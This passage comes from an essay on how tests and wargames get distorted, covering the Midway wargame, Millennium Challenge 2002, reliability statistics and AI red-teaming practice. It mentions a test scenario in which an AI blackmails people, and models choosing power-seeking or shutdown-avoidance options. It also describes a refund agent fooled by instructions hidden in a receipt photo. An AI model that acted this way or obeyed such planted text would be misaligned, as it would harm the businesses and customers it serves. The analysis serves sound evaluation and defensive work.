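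During the game, bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' planes were away. Lieutenant Commander Okumiya, one of the umpires, threw dice under the rules and announced nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which left Akagi slightly damaged and Kaga still sunk. Kaga then reappeared in the next part of the game, an invasion of New Caledonia and Fiji. Okumiya and Mitsuo Fuchida, who had commanded Akagi's air group, tell this story in a book they wrote after the war. They add that the umpires' verdicts on air combat were juggled too, "always in favor of the Japanese forces", in a passage quoted in the blog post *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011).

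A month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two more carriers. Many writers have treated Ugaki's ruling as a warning against arrogance. In their history of the battle, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully call the whole game "four days of scripted silliness".

Ugaki's defenders have the better argument on the ruling itself. The bombers in the game were flying level at high altitude, and such bombers rarely hit a moving ship. Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) points out that in the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers and hit none of them. Dive bombers from the American carriers sank them. Rubel also thinks the umpires were justified, because a very unlikely dice roll can obscure everything a game is meant to show. In one of his college's games, a small fleet crushed a larger one after winning five rolls in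 a row, each with a 20 per cent chance. That should happen about three times in 10,000 games, and most wargames are played only once.

The museum's curator also doubts Fuchida, who was wrong about important parts of the battle and falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender. The curator calls him the only eyewitness to have written about the game, but Okumiya, who threw the dice, also had a part in the book. That makes the story harder to dismiss, though Okumiya wasn't impartial either. The blog's author suspects that both men wanted to shift blame for the defeat from Yamamoto and themselves to Ugaki.

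Even if Ugaki's ruling was right, the way he made it was a problem. If the rules allowed level bombers to score nine hits, the rules were wrong and should have been corrected before the game. An umpire who waits for the result, and intervenes only when it hurts his own side, will make the plan look better than it is, even if each correction is reasonable. The claim that Ugaki did this depends on Fuchida and Okumiya's word "always", which nobody can now check.

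Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, applies the CNA framework to the game and puts more weight on a second ruling. The officer playing the Americans brought his carriers out early and struck the Japanese from the flank, but an umpire declared the move impossible and reversed it. If true, this would be much more damaging than the dice ruling, because the American carriers did wait off that flank in June. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, they were perfectly placed to ambush the Japanese while the strike on Midway was returning. The evidence for the story is thin. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* traces it to an angry 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese officer, who repeated it second-hand. Fuchida and Okumiya leave it out, although it would have suited their account.

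The Japanese response to a question from Yamamoto is the better-attested failure. He asked what the carriers would do if an American fleet caught them while their aircraft were attacking Midway. An officer on the carrier force's staff answered with a slogan meaning roughly "we'll wipe them out". Rubel thinks the planners then ignored the question, since they didn't even add searches in the direction of a possible American fleet. He is a little too harsh, because Yamamoto ordered the carrier force to hold back half its bombers, armed with torpedoes, in case American ships appeared. Hanson reports that the force failed to follow this order in the battle. In a further game on 25 May, the umpires let one Japanese carrier sink and two more suffer damage, which counts against the idea that they rigged everything, but the fleet sailed within days on much the same plan.

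The Japanese navy had responded better to a war game the year before. When its officers gamed the attack on Pearl Harbor in September 1941, the defenders' patrols found the attackers, blunted both waves and sank two carriers. The planners changed the route so that the carriers would approach from the north and make the last run at night. By May 1942 the officers were much less willing to accept losing a war game. Vice Admiral Nagumo, who was to lead the carriers, disliked the plan but kept quiet, saying privately that he would rather die at Midway than be called a coward. Historians disagree about the dice, but with officers that reluctant to speak and a fixed sailing date, an honest umpire might not have changed the plan either.

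### Where distortions enter an AI evaluation

Most of the ten elements in the wargamers' writing about fleets have a close counterpart in a safety test of an AI agent. Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to approve refunds without a human, and the agent's developer tests whether fraudsters can talk it into paying.

The developer starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm and how. It serves the same purpose as a game's objectives. If it covers customers who lie but leaves out criminals who hide instructions to the agent in a photographed receipt, testing based on it will not reveal that weakness. The 2017 group lists the military version of this trick, leaving cyber attacks out of a game about missile targeting. A vague aim such as "test for misuse" is also convenient, because almost any result will satisfy it.

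The developer then writes 200 fraud scenarios based on the shop's old complaint files, which contain only the frauds that somebody caught. If the product relies on each customer having a single account, the developer will probably assume this in the scenarios too, much as the planners of the Midway attack assumed that the American carriers would be in port. Designers can also distort a test so that the system looks more dangerous than it is, which is what critics said happened in Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

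The developer might then hire 20 attackers for two days, limit each to ten messages, and pay them the same whether or not they succeed. Some will soon lose interest, and few will know much about refund fraud. Organisers can also restrain the attackers once they start to win, as they did in Millennium Challenge 2002.

The grader, often another language model, marks which attempts succeeded. Suppose it checks for cash refunds but not store vouchers. It flags ten of the 200 attempts as failures by the agent. The engineers read those ten transcripts, dismiss four as unrealistic and report six failures, or 3 per cent. Nobody reads the other 190 transcripts, including eight in which the agent gave a fraudster a voucher. A full check would have found 14 failures, or 7 per cent. The engineers may have been right to dismiss all four cases, just as Ugaki was probably right about the bombers.

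The rule for when testing ends can let a flawed agent pass. Suppose an agent gives in to 5 per cent of attacks and passes if it resists 20 in a row. Its chance of passing on the first try is about 36 per cent. If the developer makes a small change that fixes nothing after each failure and tests again, the chance of passing within five tries is about 89 per cent. Wargames more often have the opposite problem, since they have to end on a fixed date even if the players haven't reached the part that matters.

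Finally, the report can leave out details. "The agent resisted 20 attacks in a row" would be true of that clean batch but would omit the earlier batches, the vouchers and the hidden instructions. Executives may see only an even shorter version. The 2017 group complains that hardly anyone reads a full game report, because people prefer the briefing they get right after play.

A developer could make every one of these choices in good faith, and each would seem minor to them. Many of the remedies take little effort. The developer can write down the threat model and the stopping rule before testing, have someone read a sample of the passes as well as the failures, and publish the number of discarded runs. Unlike Ugaki, AI testers can also check whether a result is a fluke by running the same attack another thousand times. But as the clean batch shows, being able to repeat tests also makes it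 easier to keep going until they get the answer they want.

### Security theater

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this criticism in AI in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They examined red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in which version of a system they tested, who attacked it and with what resources, and how the results were used. The researchers concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk came close to security theatre, although companies might well be doing useful work in private. They offered questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, much the same remedy as the one proposed in the CNA paper 20 years earlier.

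That description was fair when the practice was young, but some of it is now out of date. There has been real progress on what happens to the results, which was still the main worry of Majumdar and colleagues in 2025. OpenAI cancelled its own demonstration of GPT-6.1 Astra, which a company interested only in publicity would probably not have done.

It is still reasonable to object to private testing, because when a model passes, the public usually learns that it passed but much less about which attacks the testers left out or how many runs they discarded.

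### "A game was never meant to predict"

Wargamers reply that much of this criticism holds games to the wrong standard. A game lets people explore decisions and see how parts of a problem connect. Rubel writes that it can "never be truly predictive", because war depends on thousands of accidents that no commander controls. In the most common kind of military game, umpires may begin with the situation the sponsor wants to study next and work back to battle results that would lead there. Such a game can't show who would win, but it can still reveal a gap in a plan. In one exercise, a state emergency agency learned that it had to ask formally for federal help in a disaster, which was worth knowing however unrealistic the scenario was.

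This is a good defence of exploratory games, even the one aboard the Yamato. That game only had to lead someone to ask what would happen if the Americans were already there, which Yamamoto did. Nobody could reasonably expect it to forecast the loss of four carriers.

The reply doesn't work for a demonstration used to sell or approve a system. When HII's executive called its autonomous boats "mission-ready", the executive was predicting how they would perform on missions. If the trials behind that prediction were never meant to predict anything, they give the Marine Corps no reason to expect the boat to work. Sponsors are also tempted to treat a game as exploration when they lose and as proof when they win. Rubel saw this happen after a large Navy game in 2000. The report glowingly endorsed fast, networked command, but the game's directors had pressed the small group playing the national leadership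 to decide quickly and aggressively, which allowed the friendly side to strike first and win.

Another of Rubel's observations offers a better defence of capability demonstrations. In a game about command and control, the battle is imaginary but the officers really are passing orders to one another, so an analyst can learn how orders are passed by watching it happen. Likewise, a drone boat that crosses 500 miles of sea in a trial has really crossed it, even if the vessel it then chases is only pretending to flee. An AI model that breaks into a practice network has really written code that works against that network's defences, so it has that ability whatever the sponsor hoped for. A developer's report that the model failed to break in is much weaker evidence, because a narrow threat model, a lenient grader or a tester who gave up early could each have produced the same report.

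## The case that failure rates can be learned only from use

Reliability engineers, who estimate how often machines fail, would distrust a small trial that found no failures even if the sponsor were honest, the grader made no mistakes and nobody discarded a run. A few hundred runs can't distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand uses, which may be far too often for a busy service. Their argument implies that people can learn a low failure rate only by using the system and keeping careful records.

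### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each run and that the runs are independent. It gets through one run with probability 1 − p and through n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean trial leaves plausible, engineers look for the p at which a clean trial would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

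Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A system with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such trials. After a trial with no failures, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n.

Twenty missile shots without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. For an AI agent, a thousand runs without a failure put the limit at 0.3 per cent, which is 30,000 failures a day if customers use the agent 10 million times a day. The true number may be zero, but the trial does not show that it is. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million runs without a failure, which is as many times as customers use the agent in three days.

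In practice, n is often smaller than the number of runs. A thousand runs of the same 50 prompts cover only 50 situations. If an automated grader detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### Cars and aircraft

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same equation to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a run. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. The cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

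Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for harder questions and for commoner kinds of failure:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With no failures, that the rate is no worse than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That the rate is 20 per cent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

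The last row assumes that the cars are 20 per cent better and gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If they were only 5 per cent better, the figure for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles. Safer cars also take longer to measure, because they have fewer failures to count. Google's whole fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before selling the cars.

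Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

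When engineers test software and fix the bugs they find, the common bugs turn up first, and each one left behind is rarer and takes longer to appear. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to plot how failure rates fell as engineers fixed bugs, then extended the curve. Over the first six bugs, one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. But on the fitted curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years.

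Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested much faster. This exception matters more now than in 1993 because a developer can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once, so thirty million test runs may be feasible. But somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes much longer than producing the answer. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software engineer Littlewood likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

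### Trials in the wrong situations

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble use. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures look random only because the world sends it inputs in an unpredictable order. If testers choose different inputs, they measure a different rate. The weighted sum for the drone boat, which had two settings, extends to every situation s that a system meets:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of uses in situation s × failure rate in situation s)

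If a delivery robot gets stuck on one road crossing in 10,000 by day and one in 20 by night, and a fifth of its crossings are at night, it gets stuck on about 1 per cent of crossings overall ((0.8 × 0.0001) + (0.2 × 0.05)). A team that tests it during office hours, on 1,000 daytime crossings, has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The 3/n bound would then put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent, when the true rate is more than three times that. A team that suspects the robot does worse at night, and so runs 900 of its 1,000 crossings then, would see about 45 failures and report a rate of 4.5 per cent, more than four times the true rate.

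Both teams could correct their estimates by measuring the failure rates for day and night separately and weighting them by the robot's actual timetable. But the estimates would be out of date as soon as the company added late-night food deliveries.

The overall failure rate also includes failures in situations that nobody thought of. Suppose that tests cover the situations in 99 per cent of a robot's uses. The robot might fail every time in the other 1 per cent, so testers can't claim an overall failure rate below 1 per cent, however many tests it passes, unless they can assume something about those situations. Without such an assumption, claiming a rate of one in a million would require them to be sure that untested situations make up less than one in a million uses.

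### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures also discards information about how likely a model was to fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have almost no chance of answering it, or it may answer it once in 200 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this difference in likelihood to forecast failures that hadn't yet appeared in a test.

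For each query, they estimated p, the probability that the model's output would show the unwanted behaviour. In most of the experiments they read it from the probability the model gave to a particular harmful answer, and in others they sampled many answers and counted. They then converted p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods and other rare maxima, suggests that among the most dangerous queries the scores often follow a simple pattern:

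ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. They forecast the worst of 90,000 queries by finding the score at which the line reaches a share of one in 90,000.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method's forecasts of the worst query were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers.

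The researchers also forecast whether changes to a model's standing instructions would lead it to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their predictions of the worst-case probability were off by about 5 percentage points on average. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks the wrong option on a questionnaire may behave differently when doing real work.

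The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing a bad output, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad output in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this is about 63 per cent.

This improves on the 3/n bound, which is only a ceiling and treats a near miss as a success, but it depends on stronger assumptions. The line has to stay straight beyond the tested queries, and the test queries have to come from the same distribution as those in use. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the two distributions differ, or when attackers adapt to the model's answers. The largest extrapolation they checked was about 1,000-fold, but going from 1,000 tests to 10 million daily uses is 10,000-fold. If the forecast is 30,000 failures a day,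 a factor-of-ten error also means the true number could be anywhere from 3,000 to 300,000.

Jones and colleagues' method lets a developer learn more from a small sample, but the developer still needs a record of use to know whether the sample is representative. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small beta test, and OpenAI has since tried to make tests more like actual use with its deployment simulation.

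### The record of driverless taxis

The best example of learning from use is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers).

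Waymo needed far fewer miles for this than the 161 million in the table because the gap is far wider than 20 per cent, and a larger difference takes fewer miles to detect. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard. The record does include deaths. NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 collision as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, and a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither fact establishes that the Waymo was to blame. Waymo says it still doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

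An outside study supports the general picture, but with smaller numbers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It read each crash description and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco the reduction in reportable crashes was only 35 per cent, and in Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for humans, though on a small sample.

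Comparing the cars with human drivers also requires the weighted sum. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A company could therefore look much safer or more dangerous than its rivals just by driving in a different city. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human rate by where its own cars drive, including which parts of a city.

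The weighting covers only the situations in the record. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities get little or no snow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. It adds that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82 per cent.

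A crash count doesn't explain the crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* covers the 45 crashes over six months of 2025 that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. The Waymo was standing still in 24 of them, and another vehicle rear-ended it in 7 more. These details make the software look better than the raw count does. However, Hawkins (2026) reports in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some software fixes failed to solve problems that had appeared on the road.

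Such fixes also complicate the statistics. Waymo pools miles from all its software releases because dividing them up would leave too few for each. The total therefore covers a series of programs, most of which are no longer in use. A new release could have a fault that none of the earlier ones had, and the 271 million miles wouldn't include it. Even Waymo, which has the best record of use, relies on staged tests and simulations to approve each release, and uses the road record afterwards to check whether that process works. For deaths, where the record is too short, it points to simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona.

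Few other developers could produce a record like this. They have to report crashes to the federal government but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Crash reports without mileage don't give a crash rate. AI companies can count uses more easily because every request passes through their computers, but they often can't see what happened next. A customer who copies a wrong answer into a tax return may not discover the failure for a year.

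### Early users and enemies

Learning from use means that people rely on a system before anyone knows how often it fails. By Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths. The people at risk include pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, did not choose to use a driverless taxi. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that safety depends on whether risk is transferred from one group to another as well as on net failure rates. A fleet could halve deaths overall while doubling them among cyclists. That hasn't happened at Waymo, which reports 86 per cent fewer crashes with injured cyclists, but nobody could have known this from the first million miles.

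Kalra and Paddock themselves proposed pilot studies, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. Delaying deployment also does harm, because human drivers kill people every day. The argument for learning from use is strong for cars, where the existing alternative is dangerous and each failure harms a few people at most. It is much weaker for systems such as software that controls a nuclear reactor, because the first failure could be a catastrophe and it would be unacceptable to wait for failures in order to measure their rate.

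Weapons raise a different problem. A navy could run the Watcher on peacetime patrols for years and build up an excellent record, but almost none of that record would involve someone jamming its radio or shooting at it, which might make up most of a war. The patrols would therefore show next to nothing about how the Watcher copes with an enemy. They would still help predict engine failures, since an engine that breaks down every 200 hours on patrol will probably break down at least as often in combat.

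An average failure rate is also less useful when an adversary can choose the conditions, as the drone boat's enemy did by always fleeing towards the fishing fleet. Similarly, if one request in 100,000 reliably gets past an AI model's safeguards, ordinary users may almost never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online for others. The owner needs to know the failure rate in the worst situation an attacker can bring about, and neither a long record of ordinary use nor a random sample of test queries is likely to include that situation.

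## Does a scripted opponent hide failures? Millennium Challenge 2002

Testers need an opponent who is free to look for a weapon's worst conditions if they want to find them before an enemy does. In the summer of 2002, the US military recruited a very good opponent for Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise, but within a week it took command of his forces away from him.

He was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general. His secret report of 12 August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), goes through the restrictions on his side one by one. For most, it gives the organisers' reason and then his own estimate of how badly the restriction would distort the conclusions. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of the report, which five agencies reviewed.

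US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters responsible for getting the four services to fight together, ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August. General William Kernan, who led the command, and Major General Dean Cash, who ran its experiments, described the exercise to reporters that September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). About 13,500 people took part. Some used real aircraft, ships and vehicles at nine sites, and others fought on computers at 17 more, where 42 linked models calculated the results. The scenario was set in 2007 and pitted Blue, the American side, against Red, the forces of a rogue general who controlled more than half of a Middle Eastern country.

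### Demonstrate and assess

The command wanted to test an idea called rapid decisive operations, in which Blue would end a war quickly by striking whatever the enemy's leaders most valued instead of wearing down their army. This idea depended on two others. In effects-based operations, commanders choose actions, including diplomatic and economic ones, for their effect on the enemy's will and ability to resist. An operational net assessment is a database and a process that staff use to model the enemy as a system of linked parts and try to predict what will happen if Blue puts pressure on one of them.

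According to Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, the hypothesis was that with an improved joint headquarters and these two methods, the American forces of 2007 could carry out rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy of that year. Myers, an analyst at the command, describes the exercise's mission as both demonstrating this ability and producing recommendations. In U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the stated purpose is only to assess the ability.

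Van Riper had collected the planning documents before play began, and found that the exercise directive gave the purpose as to "demonstrate and assess" the concept. These aims conflict, because assessing a concept means allowing it to fail, and organisers who want to demonstrate it need it to work. The analysis plan leaned towards demonstration. It defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, which left out rejecting it. Cash nevertheless told reporters that as an experimenter he wanted concepts to fail and worked hard to make them fail.

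The command also needed to show results. Government Executive's *Military experimentation effort slow to get off the ground* (2002) reports that nearly four years of joint experiments had produced three recommendations by the time of an audit that year, none of which had been approved. Before the exercise, DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* reported that the Defense Department and Congress would use the data to judge how effective the force was.

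Van Riper had reason to be wary. In May 2001 the command had run a smaller forerunner, Unified Vision. According to Micah Zenko's account in War on the Rocks, the organisers assumed that future sensors would find Red's missiles, so they credited Blue with destroying them even though Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations.

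The assumption about future sensors undermined the conclusion here, although such an assumption can be reasonable in a game about the future. Myers writes that effects-based action requires detailed knowledge of the enemy. If the organisers give players the benefit of that knowledge, the exercise can't show whether a real staff would obtain it.

When Van Riper complained, he was promised that the next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise". On the eve of Millennium Challenge, Kernan publicly repeated the promise and said that the opposing force "has the ability to win here".

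### The strike on the fleet

Red prepared its attack to minimise what Blue's electronic surveillance could pick up. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights instead of by radio. Even so, a Blue intelligence summary of 15 July described Red training as consistent with a synchronised missile attack on an important ship. On 26 July Red rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

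Blue had also given Red an ultimatum that expired at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July. Van Riper assumed the war would start then and decided to strike first. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft overwhelmed the fleet's defences and destroyed 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

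The expert who assessed the damage was a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare. The controllers, who ran the exercise and had the final say on adjudication, decided that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Several ships that the expert had ruled out of action came back as fully operational. Van Riper explains that the controllers had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise", so the figure of four was not an estimate of the damage the attack would have done.

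The expert's count has problems too, because faults in the models helped Red. Kernan told reporters that the real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the American coast. The software copied their positions into the simulated Gulf, which put a fleet that would normally fight from over the horizon within sight of Red's shore. "Didn't even think about it," he said. The model of the ships' defensive weapons came from open-ocean warfare. When the controllers switched it on among civilian traffic, the simulated ships fired at airliners and merchant vessels, so the controllers had to shut it off.

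Van Riper himself reports another fault, which stopped some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. The expert later removed every hit by an air-launched missile and recalculated, and Blue lost one ship fewer, the cruiser Antietam. This check was useful, but it didn't correct the fleet's position or any effect of the missing defences on missiles fired from ships or land. With correct models, the attack might well have destroyed fewer than 19 ships, but nobody can say how many fewer.

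Blue's failure to see the attack coming is much better evidence than the number of ships it lost. Cash could see both sides' plans, and he watched Blue's staff miss the signs. The operational net assessment was supposed to reveal this kind of threat, and Cash told reporters that "obviously, it failed". Blue's commander had sensed the danger from talking to other commanders, but his staff, who relied on the new tool, had not. The modelling faults don't explain this, since the staff missed the signs before any simulated missile hit a ship. The episode shows that one of the concepts under test could fail, and it happened in the part of the exercise where Red had the most freedom.

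### From free play to a script

The controllers refloated the ships and carried on. I don't think this is the worst part of the story, though it is the part people usually find outrageous. Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart in a remark quoted on the web page *Millennium Challenge*. He said that if Red killed him on the first day, he could do nothing for the next 13 days, or the organisers could revive him and get 13 more days of experiment. They would have lost little by playing on if they had kept the first result and analysed it separately.

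The exercise lost more of its value as evidence through the limits later placed on Red. Before play began, the controllers had already ruled that Red could not start significant attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning, because they lacked the staff to run the simulation around the clock. On 28 July they issued more detailed night rules, and at 3.40 the next morning they changed them again. The last version allowed Blue's ground forces to start a fight, but Red's could only defend themselves. For half of each day, the exercise could therefore no longer show how Blue would cope with an enemy who chose when to attack.

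Later on 29 July, the exercise director began giving orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Paratroopers and Marines were about to make real landings on fixed dates, and Blue had not yet cleared the way for them in the simulation. So the controllers, in messages Van Riper quotes, told Red's remaining air defence batteries to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes", and planned to turn the batteries off in the computer if the strikes didn't work. One controller worried that the list of targets "may be overkill" but added that the landing force needed a corridor.

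The landings therefore can't show whether Blue could find and destroy air defences that Red was trying to hide. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the general commanding the air component reports that stealth aircraft got inside the threat area and were able to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. That may be true, since Blue had destroyed several batteries before the order went out. But an analyst scoring the air campaign has to separate the batteries that Blue found from the ones that Red was ordered to reveal.

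Red also lost the use of its most threatening weapons, its chemical ones. On 29 July Van Riper said he would use them if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow it because it didn't fit the "persona" of the Red general. Van Riper writes in his report that he was following the persona he had been given, and that it clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons. When Red asked again on 1 August, the controllers said Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. Two days later they let Blue's senior mentor, an adviser to Blue's commander, control where the weapons were. Kernan gave a more practical reason in September, saying that lingering chemicals would have forced Blue to wait or land elsewhere, and that he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours.

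On 5 August Blue's planners found that they couldn't assemble enough force to take four disputed islands. The controllers made Red's troops on two of them surrender, so Blue had to attack only the other two. Van Riper offers three explanations for the shortfall: the designers had made Red too strong, the net assessment had failed to direct Blue's attacks to the right places, or the models had left Red with more troops than it should have. These explanations have very different implications for the concept. If the controllers had let Blue attack and fail, or hold back and look for another way, they might have learned which explanation was right.

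Blue couldn't find the Red general either. The controllers scripted his location each day from 5 August until 9 August, when Blue's special forces killed him as planned. Cash told reporters that the net assessment had persuaded Blue's commander to go after key individuals instead of relying on a large conventional attack. Van Riper describes an earlier planned raid that the commander had praised on similar grounds. He says the information for it came straight from the controllers' special operations cell, and that they later worked backwards to connect it to the database.

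### How much each restriction mattered

Van Riper called his ratings subjective, and he was an aggrieved party. He also couldn't see Blue's side while the exercise was running. Even so, the ratings are more discriminating than one would expect from a man who only wanted to complain. He thought that biased news coverage inside the game, for example, had only a minor influence. These are some of the others:

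| Restriction on Red | Reason the controllers gave | Effect on the assessment, in Van Riper's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attacks on Blue's first forces as they moved to the Gulf | Blue couldn't revise its orders before play began | Moderate |
| No blurring of the link between Red's general and the national leader at the start | Staff from civilian agencies had real work to do | Significant |
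| No major night attacks | Too few staff | Significant |
| Night rules changed twice | None recorded | Minimal, but nobody should use the night results |
| No shooting down of aircraft that were bringing in Blue's forces | The deployment computer had too little memory to stop or change its run | Moderate to significant |
| Exercise director takes over Red's forces | The simulation had to match the live landings | Very significant |
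| No chemical weapons | Out of character, then too secret | Significant |
| Scripted surrender on two islands | Blue lacked the force to attack all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

Most of the reasons are mundane. A computer ran short of memory, people had other jobs, and aircraft were due back. The controllers could produce a Blue victory without planning one, by solving each day's problem in whatever way kept the exercise moving. Scripting comes from full timetables as well as from senior people who interfere in games, such as those Downes-Martin describes.

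The organisers also gave Blue more interceptors than it would have had in 2007, when the scenario was set. Blue fired 117 at Red's ballistic missiles, 68 of one type and 49 of another. The Navy expected the first 50 interceptors able to do this job in 2008. Even if those had arrived a year early, Blue fired 67 more than would have existed. Van Riper gave Blue's missile defence no rating and wrote that "absolutely no conclusions" should be drawn from its success. With only 50 interceptors, Blue would have had to choose which missiles to stop, and Red could have kept firing until Blue ran out.

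### The command's defence

Kernan mainly argued that Van Riper treated the event as an exercise, in which two sides fight, when it was an experiment. The command needed to see whether a headquarters could plan a forced landing or a sudden raid at short notice, so it had to make those events happen. He said that for one raid, whether Blue won mattered less than whether its commander could gather intelligence, decide, and pass on his orders in time. If Red had blocked the raid, the experimenters would have had no planning to observe.

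He was also right that every exercise has constraints. The war in Afghanistan was using many of the same aircraft and ships, and had taken away the headquarters originally meant to lead Blue. Paratroopers could land in only a limited number of places in the United States. A military officer quoted by Dawn said that Blue had been constrained as well, and that "you can't stop the entire game when one side gets too clever".

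This justifies many of the restrictions but not the conclusions people drew from the results. A commander who has an aircraft for only 36 hours may have to declare its path clear, but should not then count the clear path as evidence. Kernan insisted to reporters that "we did not preconceive anything", but the command's own final report, in a passage quoted on the *Millennium Challenge* web page, says that free play was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. Kernan also regretted using the words "free play".

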